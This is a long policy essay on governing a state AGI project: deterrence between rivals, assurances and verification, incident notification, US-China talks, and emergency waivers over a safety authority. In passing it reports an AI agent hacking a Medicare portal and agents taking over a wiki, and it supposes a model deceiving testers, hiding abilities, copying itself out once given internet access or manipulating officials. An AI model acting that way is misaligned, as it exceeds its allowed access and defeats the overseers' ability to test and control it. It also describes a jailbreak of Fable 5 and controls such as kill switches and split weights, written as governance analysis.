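*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, argues that states would sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. A state that succeeded might be able to disarm or coerce all the others, and one that lost control of its system could harm them too. Rivals would therefore have reason to act before the project finished, starting with spying and covert sabotage and moving on to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it could keep the peace, because no state would expect a bid for dominance to work.

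The main criticism is that nobody can see when a rival has crossed the line. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but an AI project might make its decisive advance through a better algorithm, with no visible change at the data centre. Another state could therefore strike too late, or attack a project that was years from success. Sabotage might also only delay the project if it had copies of its weights elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues expect espionage to provide enough warning, but the security the project needs to protect its weights would also keep out spies who might have reported that it posed no threat.

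Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could be dangerous even if it is a poor way to keep the peace, because a government might try sabotage if it believes there is a chance of success.

### A simple model of the rival's choice

Suppose a rival can either hold back or sabotage the project. Sabotage costs it C, including any retaliation, and for now assume that it always works. If the rival holds back, the project succeeds with probability q. The rival then loses L if the project's government uses AGI to dominate it. If a is the rival's confidence that the government will keep its promise not to do this, the rival holds back only if

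(1 − a) × q × L < C

With q = 0.5, L = 100 and C = 10, the left side is 50 × (1 − a), so a must exceed 0.8, which means the rival has to be more than 80 per cent sure that the promise will hold. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| The project's chance of success rises to 0.9 | 89% |
| Sabotage costs the rival 30 instead of 10 | 40% |
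| Sabotage works only half the time, and the promise survives a failed attempt | 60% |
| The rival gains 20 if the project succeeds and the promise is kept | 67% |
| There is also a 5% chance that the project loses control of its system, costing the rival 100 | 90% |

The numbers are invented, but the direction of each effect is informative. The closer a project gets to success, the more convincing its assurances need to be, so a government that leaves diplomacy until AGI is near will find it harder. If the chance of losing control rose to 10 per cent, no promise about the government's intentions would be enough, because the rival would expect to lose 10 from accidents alone. A rival might therefore care about the safety authority almost as much as about any treaty.

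The model represents a state as a single rational decision-maker. Real leaders might hold back from attacking because they fear a war, or attack because a general has exaggerated q.

### Why the promise is worth least after success

Until a government's AGI project succeeds, the government has a selfish reason to reassure rival states, because they could damage the project. Once it succeeds, rivals may no longer be able to punish a broken promise, which is also when the promise matters. Their confidence therefore has to rest on how the government will behave when nothing forces it to behave well. This is an extreme form of the general problem of binding a state, since AGI could remove both foreign pressure and domestic restraints.

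A president's sincere promise would not be enough to reassure rival states, because a successor might control the finished system. The project could give other states something valuable early, or a physical means of stopping the project. It could also train the system to refuse to attack or subvert other countries, and let foreign experts examine the training. But whoever held the weights could later remove this refusal with further training.

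### What a project could promise

| Commitment | What the rival receives before AGI exists | How it could check |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for sovereignty: no use of AI to conquer, coerce or overthrow the rival | Only the promise | Hardly at all until somebody breaks it |
| Shared access and income | Use of current models and regular payments | It either receives them or does not |
| Notice of incidents | Warnings about escaped agents and similar dangers | By comparing the warnings with incidents it finds itself |
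| Disclosure of a safety pause | News that work has stopped, and why | Through inspectors or computing logs |
| Joint limits on training | A slower or smaller project | Through inspections of chips and data centres |

A promise to respect a rival's sovereignty addresses its main fear but is the hardest assurance to check. The promise would also have to define sovereignty. China would probably want it to rule out AI-written propaganda aimed at Chinese citizens, while Americans might consider the same material free speech. A narrower promise not to use the system to disable another state's nuclear forces, government networks or leadership would leave less to argue about.

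Shared income is easy to check, but money does little to compensate a government that fears being overthrown. It works better as a supplement. In the model, for example, a gain of 20 lowers the confidence needed from 80 to 67 per cent.

If a government AGI project announces a safety pause, a rival state may pause too, or it may use the time to catch up. But if the project conceals a pause that it began because a model deceived its testers, the rival may rush into the same danger. The project could offer to stay paused for a limited time, such as 60 days, if the rival also pauses and lets inspectors confirm it. Releasing the safety finding behind the pause would help show that the offer is sincere.

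### The Intelsat plan

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a self-described work in progress, is the most detailed proposal for sharing control. It models the project on Intelsat, which governments created in 1964 to run communications satellites, with the United States as the largest owner.

"Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because they matter to the supply of advanced chips. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely. China could join later, but not as a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States would refuse to accept it as one.

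Votes would follow ownership:

- 52 per cent for the United States
- 15 per cent for the other eight founders together
- 10 per cent for countries "in good standing", half of it divided equally and half by population
- 23 per cent for sale to other countries and to companies, although companies would have no vote

The United States could win ordinary votes alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or changing the principles it is trained to follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half of the computing power would be on American territory and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, each of the nine founders would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree to decrypt them. These last two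 measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the system once it works.

A country outside the project would be in good standing if it verifiably trained no model with more than 10^27 operations without permission and did not attack members. It would get a share of the profits, paid access to some models, and the right to trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty, and to give it a fair share of newly valuable resources. Members would exclude countries not in good standing from all AI-related trade.

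The plan reassures American allies much more than it reassures China. If every country qualified, China's share of the reserved ownership would be about 0.9 per cent, and it would hold no shutdown switch and no part of the weights. It would have to stop its own largest training runs in return for a promise from a project that the United States mostly controlled. China could buy a larger share, but even all 23 per cent on sale would not let it block a major decision alone. The founders could improve the offer by giving China a part of the weights, but under the two-thirds rule the other holders could still decrypt them without its consent. China would have a veto only if decryption always required its part, and the founders' main rival could then block the use of their own system.

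Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also proposed a joint project between the United States and its allies, but left agreements with adversaries to the final phase. In the model, a rival needs the most convincing in that phase. An alliance may be easier to build first, but its members could at least exchange incident warnings with China from the first day.

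### Checking with chips

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a verification project alongside the AGI project, to develop ways for states to check each other's AI work. If evidence then showed that nobody could build AGI safely, the government could offer a rival a way to check its promises. Without those tools, it might need an agreement years before anyone could enforce one.

Large training runs are hard to hide physically. A run of 10^27 operations would occupy about 290,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, first sold in 2022, for 100 days if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Newer chips would need less space, but the site would still use a great deal of electricity. Belfield notes that chip production is also unusually concentrated. Many steps have only one to three suppliers, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

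Inspectors cannot tell what a data centre is computing just by seeing it. They would need to know how many chips exist, where they are, and what they are doing. A registry with random audits could track the number and location of chips. Belfield describes a way to check what the chips are doing, in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too slowly may be busy with a secret training run. The auditor learns nothing about the work, which makes the scheme easier for a state to accept.

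Of the available tools, chip location checks are closest to practical use. Nvidia had developed optional software for them by December 2025, but a state that wanted to hide its chips could leave it switched off. Checks on what a chip is computing appear to be mostly at the research stage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, found that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods, including features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. Most of these methods still needed technical development.

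Chips must also be secure against tampering by their owners. In October 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from processors whose security features are supposed to protect data even from the machine's operators. A government with a guarded building and a large budget could do much more. An agreement in 2026 would therefore have to rely heavily on human inspectors.

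### The Baruch Plan and the 1988 experiment

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority to control all dangerous atomic work. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after an adequate control system was working. States would also give up the right to veto punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. It had little reason to trust a United Nations in which the United States could usually win a vote, and in July the Americans tested two more bombs in the Pacific. The plan passed a United Nations commission that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

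Timing was a large part of the problem with the Baruch Plan. Soviet leaders would have had to admit inspectors and give up their own programme while the United States still had bombs, and then rely on it to give them up. Joseph Stalin might have rejected any version of the plan, since he badly wanted a bomb. Even so, an AGI plan that asked China to stop now in return for sovereignty later would have the same weakness.

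In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. By 1988 the United States still had not ratified the treaty, partly because officials disagreed about whether anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately. In that year's Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. One method used a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and scientists calculated the power of the explosion from the speed of the crushing. The countries agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

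Neither country had to trust the other with its survival during the experiment, and both learned whether the instruments worked. Better relations under Mikhail Gorbachev had made the experiment possible, so such an experiment alone is unlikely to end a rivalry.

The United States and China could try something similar with AI. Each could train a modest model in its own data centre while the other's inspectors estimated how much computation it used. The host would secretly run a second job on some of the chips. If the inspectors missed it, both governments would know they could not yet rely on a joint training limit.

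### Testing notification on the Australian breach

A promise to report incidents may be harder to keep than it sounds. OpenAI took almost three months to tell a friendly government that one of its agents had broken into an official website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents presented to Australia's parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get private data from one Australian agency and then hacked a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

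| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date, after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Australian staff notice the email in a daily check | 84 |
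| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Australian officials also took nine days to pass the warning to his office.

A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the four-week delay between OpenAI's record and its email, but not the first 54 days, when the company may not have known. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that OpenAI was also slow to notice the attack on Hugging Face. In another case, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after Reuters had revealed it, although some staff had known for weeks.

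Between rivals, such delays could be dangerous. If an American project's agent had broken into a Chinese ministry, Chinese investigators might have found it first and assumed it was an American intelligence operation. A late explanation would sound like an excuse. The project's officials would also be reluctant to explain, because they would have to admit that a secret system had escaped.

A useful notification agreement would require each side to monitor its agents continuously and to name an office that is staffed day and night. Within a day of a credible suspicion, a government could send a short message stating only that an unauthorised agent may have entered certain systems. It could send details once investigators had them. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, states took only five months to agree on a treaty requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other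 countries. But the treaty does not require notice of accidents with nuclear weapons, and governments might demand a similar exception for military AI.

### Talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments first agreed to hold talks on AI in November 2023, according to Fudan University. They met in Geneva in May 2024, but Brookings calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

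Talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to hold a government dialogue about AI (Zhu, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of wider trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, at a summit in Washington, the leaders made the dialogue regular and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

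The channel's purpose remains unclear. Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody has said which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. The two governments also use different names for the subject. The White House said both had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI.

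Before Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. His account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), includes no way to verify compliance. The agreement as he described it would also let a human approve an attack planned entirely by an AI system.

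The same week, the United States tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Each government has also resisted the other's larger aims. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China wants the United Nations to be the main forum, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But CISS, a security research centre at China's Tsinghua University, complains that Beijing has not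 publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks.

The incident channel could prevent a war over a misunderstanding, but it does little to assure China that an American AGI project would leave it alone, because the United States has promised nothing about what it would do if the project succeeded. The channel also needs capable people at both ends. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to test models and follow up on decisions, the leaders will have created "a channel rather than a process".

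### Giving an advantage to a cheat

Bessent argues that keeping America's technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. People who agree may object that assurances would give away the lead to a state that will cheat. They could cite the Soviet Union, which joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspections, so it gave the countries that obeyed it no warning of the Soviet programme.

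The risk of cheating is a good objection to a joint training limit that nobody can verify. It is a much weaker objection to incident warnings or a promise not to overthrow a foreign government, because a state gains little by breaking these commitments while the other side keeps them. For shared income and access to models, the objection is moderately strong. The project can withdraw both after a violation, but it cannot take back what the rival has already learned.

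Verification only has to catch serious violations in time to respond. If the American lead is 6 to 12 months and inspectors would detect a secret training run within two months, a rival that cheated might gain two months before the United States resumed its own work. A president might accept that risk, but if detection took a year, the whole lead could disappear.

The objection also assumes that the lead is safe without assurances. Suppose a package of assurances delays the project by five weeks, while successful sabotage would delay it by six months. The package saves time on average if it cuts the chance of successful sabotage by more than about 19 percentage points. That is a large reduction, so saving time justifies only assurances that cause fairly short delays. The case for assurances that cause longer delays depends on the chance that sabotage starts a war, or that racing causes a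 loss of control.

China can make the same objection about the United States, which has left arms control treaties before and would probably be the one holding the finished system. Giving China a shutdown switch would address that fear, but China could then stop the project just as it was about to succeed. One compromise would be a switch that works only if China and a neutral state both use it, and that halts the system for 30 days instead of destroying it.

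## Emergency powers that could set the conditions aside

If a rival seems about to build AGI first, an American president may want to drop a condition that slows the project down. The president has three legal ways to do this. The president can use a waiver in the law that created the condition, use a general emergency law that Congress passed for other purposes, or claim a constitutional power that no law can limit. The condition's drafters have the most control over the first option, because they write the waiver.

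### Waivers written into the law

American safety and environmental laws often include a waiver for national security. The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a federal facility from most pollution rules for a year at a time if doing so is in "the paramount interest of the United States". The main law on hazardous waste has a similar clause. In the 1990s, workers sued over the burning of toxic waste at a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, often called Area 51. President Bill Clinton responded in 1995 by exempting the base from any duty under that law to disclose classified information. He and later presidents kept renewing the exemption, so the one-year limit did little to restrict it.

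Another clause in the Clean Air Act lets the president exempt industrial sites from limits on toxic emissions for two years if the technology needed to comply is unavailable and the exemption serves national security. In April 2025 Trump used it to exempt dozens of coal-fired power stations run by ordinary electricity companies.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 has a tighter waiver. The labor secretary can grant exemptions to avoid serious harm to national defence, but an exemption can last beyond six months only if affected workers receive notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

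If an AGI law let the president waive the requirement for the safety authority's approval "in the interest of national security", judges would rarely question a waiver, so the authority's veto would be little more than advice.

### General emergency laws

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare an emergency but does not define one. A declaration allows the president to use well over 100 powers in other laws, and the president must tell Congress which ones he or she is using. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can vote to end it sooner, but since the courts struck down legislative vetoes, the president has been able to veto that vote.

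In 2019 Congress refused to give Trump most of the money he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border. He declared an emergency and used a law that lets the defence secretary carry out military construction "without regard to any other provision of law". Both houses voted to end the emergency, Trump vetoed the measure, and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him. The Pentagon redirected $3.6 billion for the wall. A president might use the same law to build a data centre that Congress had refused to fund, but Congress has since capped such spending at $100 million when all the projects are inside the United States, far too little for a leading data centre.

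Most powers in the **Defense Production Act** do not require a declared emergency. Biden's 2023 reporting rules for AI developers relied on the act, according to The Cairo Review. A president can control the general distribution of a material such as advanced chips only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The act also protects companies from damages for obeying an order made under it, so a laboratory that broke a safety promise because of such an order might not have to pay damages. The act gives the president power over suppliers, but it does not cancel a separate law that requires safety approval.

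The **International Emergency Economic Powers Act** (1977) covers threats that come mainly from outside the country. It lets a president who has declared an emergency investigate, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, as the US Supreme Court set out in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). A president could use it to stop a Chinese company from buying American chips. It would be little use in overriding a safety veto, because a government training run on the government's own chips involves no foreign property.

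### How closely courts read emergency laws

*Learning Resources* was about tariffs that Trump imposed in 2025 under the economic powers act, after declaring emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit. On 20 February 2026 the court ruled six to three that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. It pointed out that when Congress gives presidents power over tariffs, it does so expressly. By similar reasoning, a court would probably require clear wording before accepting that a general emergency law cancels a safety veto that Congress created for one project.

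The ruling is narrower than it may look. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), only two other justices joined the part in which Chief Justice Roberts required clear authorization for extraordinary powers and refused to make an exception for emergency laws. Three other justices who voted with him thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

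A president's lawyers could also cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the court let President Ronald Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran. The suspension carried out President Jimmy Carter's deal to free American hostages. The economic powers act did not authorize the suspension, but the court thought the act showed that Congress accepted broad presidential action in such a crisis. In 2026 the court called that case "exceedingly narrow" without overruling it.

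Even a favourable ruling could come after a training run had finished. Trump announced the first of the tariffs on 1 February 2025, more than a year before the Supreme Court's decision, and lower courts let the government keep collecting them in the meantime. A year is long enough for four consecutive 90-day training runs.

### Claims that no law can limit the president

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. No law authorized this, so he relied on his constitutional powers as president and commander-in-chief. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three, 55 days after his order. Justice Robert Jackson wrote a separate opinion whose test courts still use:

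- If Congress has authorized the president's action, presidential power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has been silent, the answer is uncertain and depends on the circumstances.
- If Congress has forbidden the action, presidential power is at its "lowest ebb", and the president wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson thought Congress had ruled out the seizure by providing other ways to deal with strikes. Presidents can still win against an express law. In 2015 the court struck down a law on how passports should describe Jerusalem, because only the president can recognize foreign governments.

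A president who overrode the safety authority would have a better argument than Truman did in one respect. Truman seized private property, whereas an AGI project would already belong to the government or work under its direction. If the Pentagon ran it, the president's lawyers could compare starting a training run to ordering a ship to sea. But the Constitution lets Congress control spending and make rules for the armed forces. Congress probably has the stronger case, especially if the project is civilian and the law expressly forbids unapproved runs.

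### The surveillance programme after September 2001

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act already had emergency provisions in 2001. The attorney general could start an urgent wiretap and then apply to the surveillance court within 24 hours, and the government could go without court orders for 15 days after Congress declared war. The act also said that it and the criminal wiretap law were the "exclusive means" of conducting such surveillance.

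On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to work outside those rules. The agency could intercept international calls and emails without a court order if it suspected that one party had links to al-Qaeda. It also collected records of Americans' phone calls and internet messages in bulk. Bush renewed the programme about every 45 days.

A small group of White House, Justice Department and NSA officials knew about it. So did the phone companies involved, a few members of Congress and, from early 2002, the surveillance court's presiding judge. One Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the early legal opinions, concluding that the act could not restrict the president in wartime. The vice president's lawyer would not let the NSA's own lawyers read them.

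Senator Rockefeller's 2003 letter of concern had no visible effect. New lawyers at the Justice Department then reviewed the opinions and concluded that part of the programme was unlawful. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify it. Two White House officials went to the hospital to ask the attorney general, John Ashcroft, who was seriously ill, to sign instead, but he also refused. Bush renewed the programme with his White House counsel's signature. Comey, the FBI director and several others prepared to resign, and Bush then suspended the bulk collection of internet records.

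The rest of the program continued, and *The New York Times* revealed the wiretapping in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year. The government then argued that Congress had implicitly allowed it by authorizing the use of force after the September 2001 attacks. The interceptions came under the surveillance court in January 2007. No official was prosecuted, and in 2008 Congress legalized a version of the interceptions in Section 702 and protected the phone companies from lawsuits. Congress also specified that only a law expressly authorizing surveillance could add to the "exclusive means" of conducting it.

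The programme had violated a clearly worded law for more than five years, even though the law included an emergency procedure. The most effective resistance came from officials whose signature the White House wanted and who were willing to resign. A safety law can give more people that leverage by requiring several signatures for a waiver, including one from someone the president did not choose.

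### The June 2026 restriction on Claude Fable 5

A government can also use exceptional powers to stop a model it thinks is dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the government learned of their report. The table draws mainly on Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

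| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 23 June | A company challenges the order in court |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

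The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off every user.

The department used export control law without relying on a declared emergency. Its letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials often use such letters to block sales of chip equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never issued one this broad.

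Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law goes that far. The letter cited a rule on military intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter itself applied to foreigners from every country. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. Both require an export, and a user who sends a question to a model and gets an answer never receives its weights or code. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

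Accounts differ on how dangerous the flaw was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He said the flaw made a cyber weapon usable. An unnamed senior official also blamed the company's response in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor. In its tests, much weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

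Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The company agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on testing rules and report malicious activity. The commerce secretary kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

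The directive took a model away from users worldwide within hours. That speed would have been very valuable if the government had been right about the danger. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this should happen through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

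An export order would restrain a state AGI project much less than it restrained Anthropic. The order stopped Fable 5 completely only because Anthropic had foreign users it could not identify. A secret project staffed by Americans with clearances could obey the same order without switching anything off.

### A blocked training run

Suppose a state project wants to start a 90-day training run. The safety authority won't approve it until the project completes two more weeks of tests, because the previous model may have hidden some of its abilities. That evening, intelligence officials report that China started a similar run three weeks ago, and the president declares a national emergency.

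If both runs take equally long, the project would still finish three weeks behind China if it skipped the tests, instead of five. To skip them, the president would have to believe that those two weeks matter more than whatever the tests might find.

The report may also be wrong. In 1958 American officials estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles as early as 1961. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed the likely sites, they lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

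**If the law has a broad waiver,** the president signs a finding that the training run serves national security, and the run starts the same night. The declaration of emergency gives the president no additional power. A one-year waiver would cover the whole run and leave nine months for using the model.

If the law has no waiver, the president's lawyers would search general emergency laws for a way around the conditions. The Defense Production Act could be used to secure more chips and make a contractor accept the work. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act could be used to hinder the Chinese project by cutting off its suppliers. Neither clearly removes the need for the safety authority's consent, and the tariff ruling gives the authority a good argument in court. But someone would have to sue quickly. The steel case took 55 days, which would be unusually fast today, and by then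 the training run would be more than 60 per cent complete.

If the lawyers turn to the Constitution, they may write a secret opinion that the commander-in-chief can order the run even if the law forbids it. They might add that Congress implicitly approved the run by funding a project to beat China, as the Bush administration relied on the authorization of force. A court might accept the claim of implicit approval if the safety law doesn't address emergencies. If the law forbids unapproved runs even in an emergency, the president would have to win in the situation where, as Justice Jackson put it, presidential power is at its "lowest ebb". Either way, the run goes ahead unless the staff refuse, a technical lock prevents it, or somebody who can sue finds out.

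### Waivers that are harder to abuse

The law could define emergencies narrowly, allowing a waiver only when an attack is under way or imminent and the blocked work would help to stop it. A report that a rival is ahead would not be enough. The law could also state that no other law overrides the safety authority unless it mentions the authority by name. A later Congress could still repeal this, but the president's lawyers could no longer find an exception in a vague older law.

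**Expiry within days.** Existing emergency powers have very different time limits.

| Power | How long it lasts before someone else must agree |
|---|---|
| US national emergency | No limit, because the president can renew it every year |
| Clean Air Act exemption for a federal facility | No limit, for the same reason |
| French state of emergency | 12 days, then parliament must vote |
| Emergency intelligence wiretap in the US today | 7 days, then the surveillance court must approve |

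An emergency waiver of the safety conditions could expire after ten days unless both houses of Congress voted to extend it. Opponents could then end a waiver without passing a bill that the president could veto. The rule suits AGI training because engineers can save a partly trained model and stop. A 90-day run would be only about 11 per cent complete after ten days.

The law must also prevent the president from issuing a new ten-day waiver on the eleventh day. If Congress does not extend a waiver, the law should require the project to lock away the partly trained model until the safety authority approves it, much as officials generally cannot use what they collected from an emergency wiretap if the surveillance court rejects it.

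A frightened legislature may keep extending emergency powers. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French National Assembly extended the state of emergency by 551 votes to 6. Further extensions kept it in force for almost two years.

Having waivers expire also gives little protection against irreversible actions. If a waiver gave a model internet access, the model could copy itself elsewhere on the first day. The law should therefore treat internet access separately from training, and perhaps allow it only when the safety authority also agrees.

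The National Emergencies Act requires the president to tell Congress about a declaration, but a president can act without declaring anything, as the 2001 surveillance programme showed. The project's computers could automatically alert the safety authority, the congressional oversight committee and a court whenever a large run starts without the usual approval. An official who wanted to hide the run would have to disable the alert, which would be a separate offence and require help from technical staff.

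The president should have to sign the waiver personally and state the danger, the evidence and the work it allows. The written record should include the safety authority's objection and the full legal opinion, so that officials cannot keep the reasoning even from their own agency's lawyers, as they did in 2001. If intelligence about a rival later proves wrong, Congress can see who relied on it.

**Technical consent.** The digital permits described earlier could expire after ten days, stopping the chips unless the keyholders issue a new permit. In an emergency, the president's key and two others might replace the safety authority's key. At least one of the other two keyholders should be a judge, because they add little protection if the president can dismiss them both. Getting around the lock would probably take longer than the two weeks of tests the government wanted to avoid.

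All these limits should apply to waivers that let work continue. Emergency orders to stop can be much easier to issue, because an unnecessary halt usually only delays the work. Hastings-Woodhouse would similarly let the president halt a run but not resume it. The Fable 5 order shows that even a halt needs some limits, since officials might use one to punish a company they dislike. A state project's director would have less reason to fear this than a private company that had publicly quarrelled with the Pentagon.

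### Why keep an override at all

Nobody drafting the law can foresee every danger, and in some emergencies a safety veto with no exceptions could do harm. Attackers might be shutting down hospitals through a software flaw that only an unapproved model can find. A war or an epidemic might leave the safety authority without enough members to vote. If work has to stop whenever seats are empty, as suggested earlier, the project could not even train a defensive model. A foreign government might also blackmail some of the members, or an AI system might manipulate them.

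A president who faces a real emergency and has no lawful way to act will probably act anyway. In 1861, as the Civil War began and Congress was in recess, Abraham Lincoln suspended the right to challenge detention in court, although the Constitution does not clearly give presidents that power. He later asked Congress whether all the other laws should go unexecuted to avoid breaking that one. Congress authorized such suspensions by law in 1863. A limited override would let a president act lawfully instead of relying on a secret legal theory that successors can reuse.

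Bush had lawful alternatives in 2001 but bypassed them. Congress amended the surveillance law that October, and in December it extended the time for emergency wiretap applications from 24 to 72 hours. If the lawful procedures were still too slow for a new kind of threat, as his supporters could say, he could have asked Congress for further changes.

A president could still bypass the conditions instead of using the override, but the override makes a bypass harder to defend, because the president has to explain why a legal procedure available at the time was not good enough. The override should lift only the need for approval and keep the notice and the written record. An automatic message to the oversight committee does not delay the work, so even an urgent emergency is no reason to switch it off.

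## What bargaining power advocates would have

A president will accept limits on emergency powers, or any other safety condition, only if refusing would mean losing something. Bargaining power therefore comes from being able to withhold something the government wants and cannot easily get elsewhere. Few advocates of safety conditions run laboratories or hold office, so they would mostly have to rely on the bargaining power of people who do.

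| Who | What they could refuse | Best moment | How the government could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | To join, or to stay | While the project is recruiting | Pay more, hire others or automate the work |
| Company boards | To sign contracts or hand over weights | Before the first contract | Use a rival, delay the company's products or compel supply |
| Owners of chips and data centres | Computing capacity | Before the state has its own sites | Put government orders first by law |
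| Allied states | Chip-making machines, market access, their citizens' labour | Before the project has all the chips it needs | Threaten trade or defence ties, or offer a share |
| Legislators with pivotal votes | Votes for the founding law and its money | Just before the vote | Trade favours, or act by executive order |
| Courts | To uphold an unlawful order | Soon after the order | Appeal, plead secrecy or change the law |
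| The public | Votes, and custom for the companies | Before an election | Keep the work secret, or point to China |

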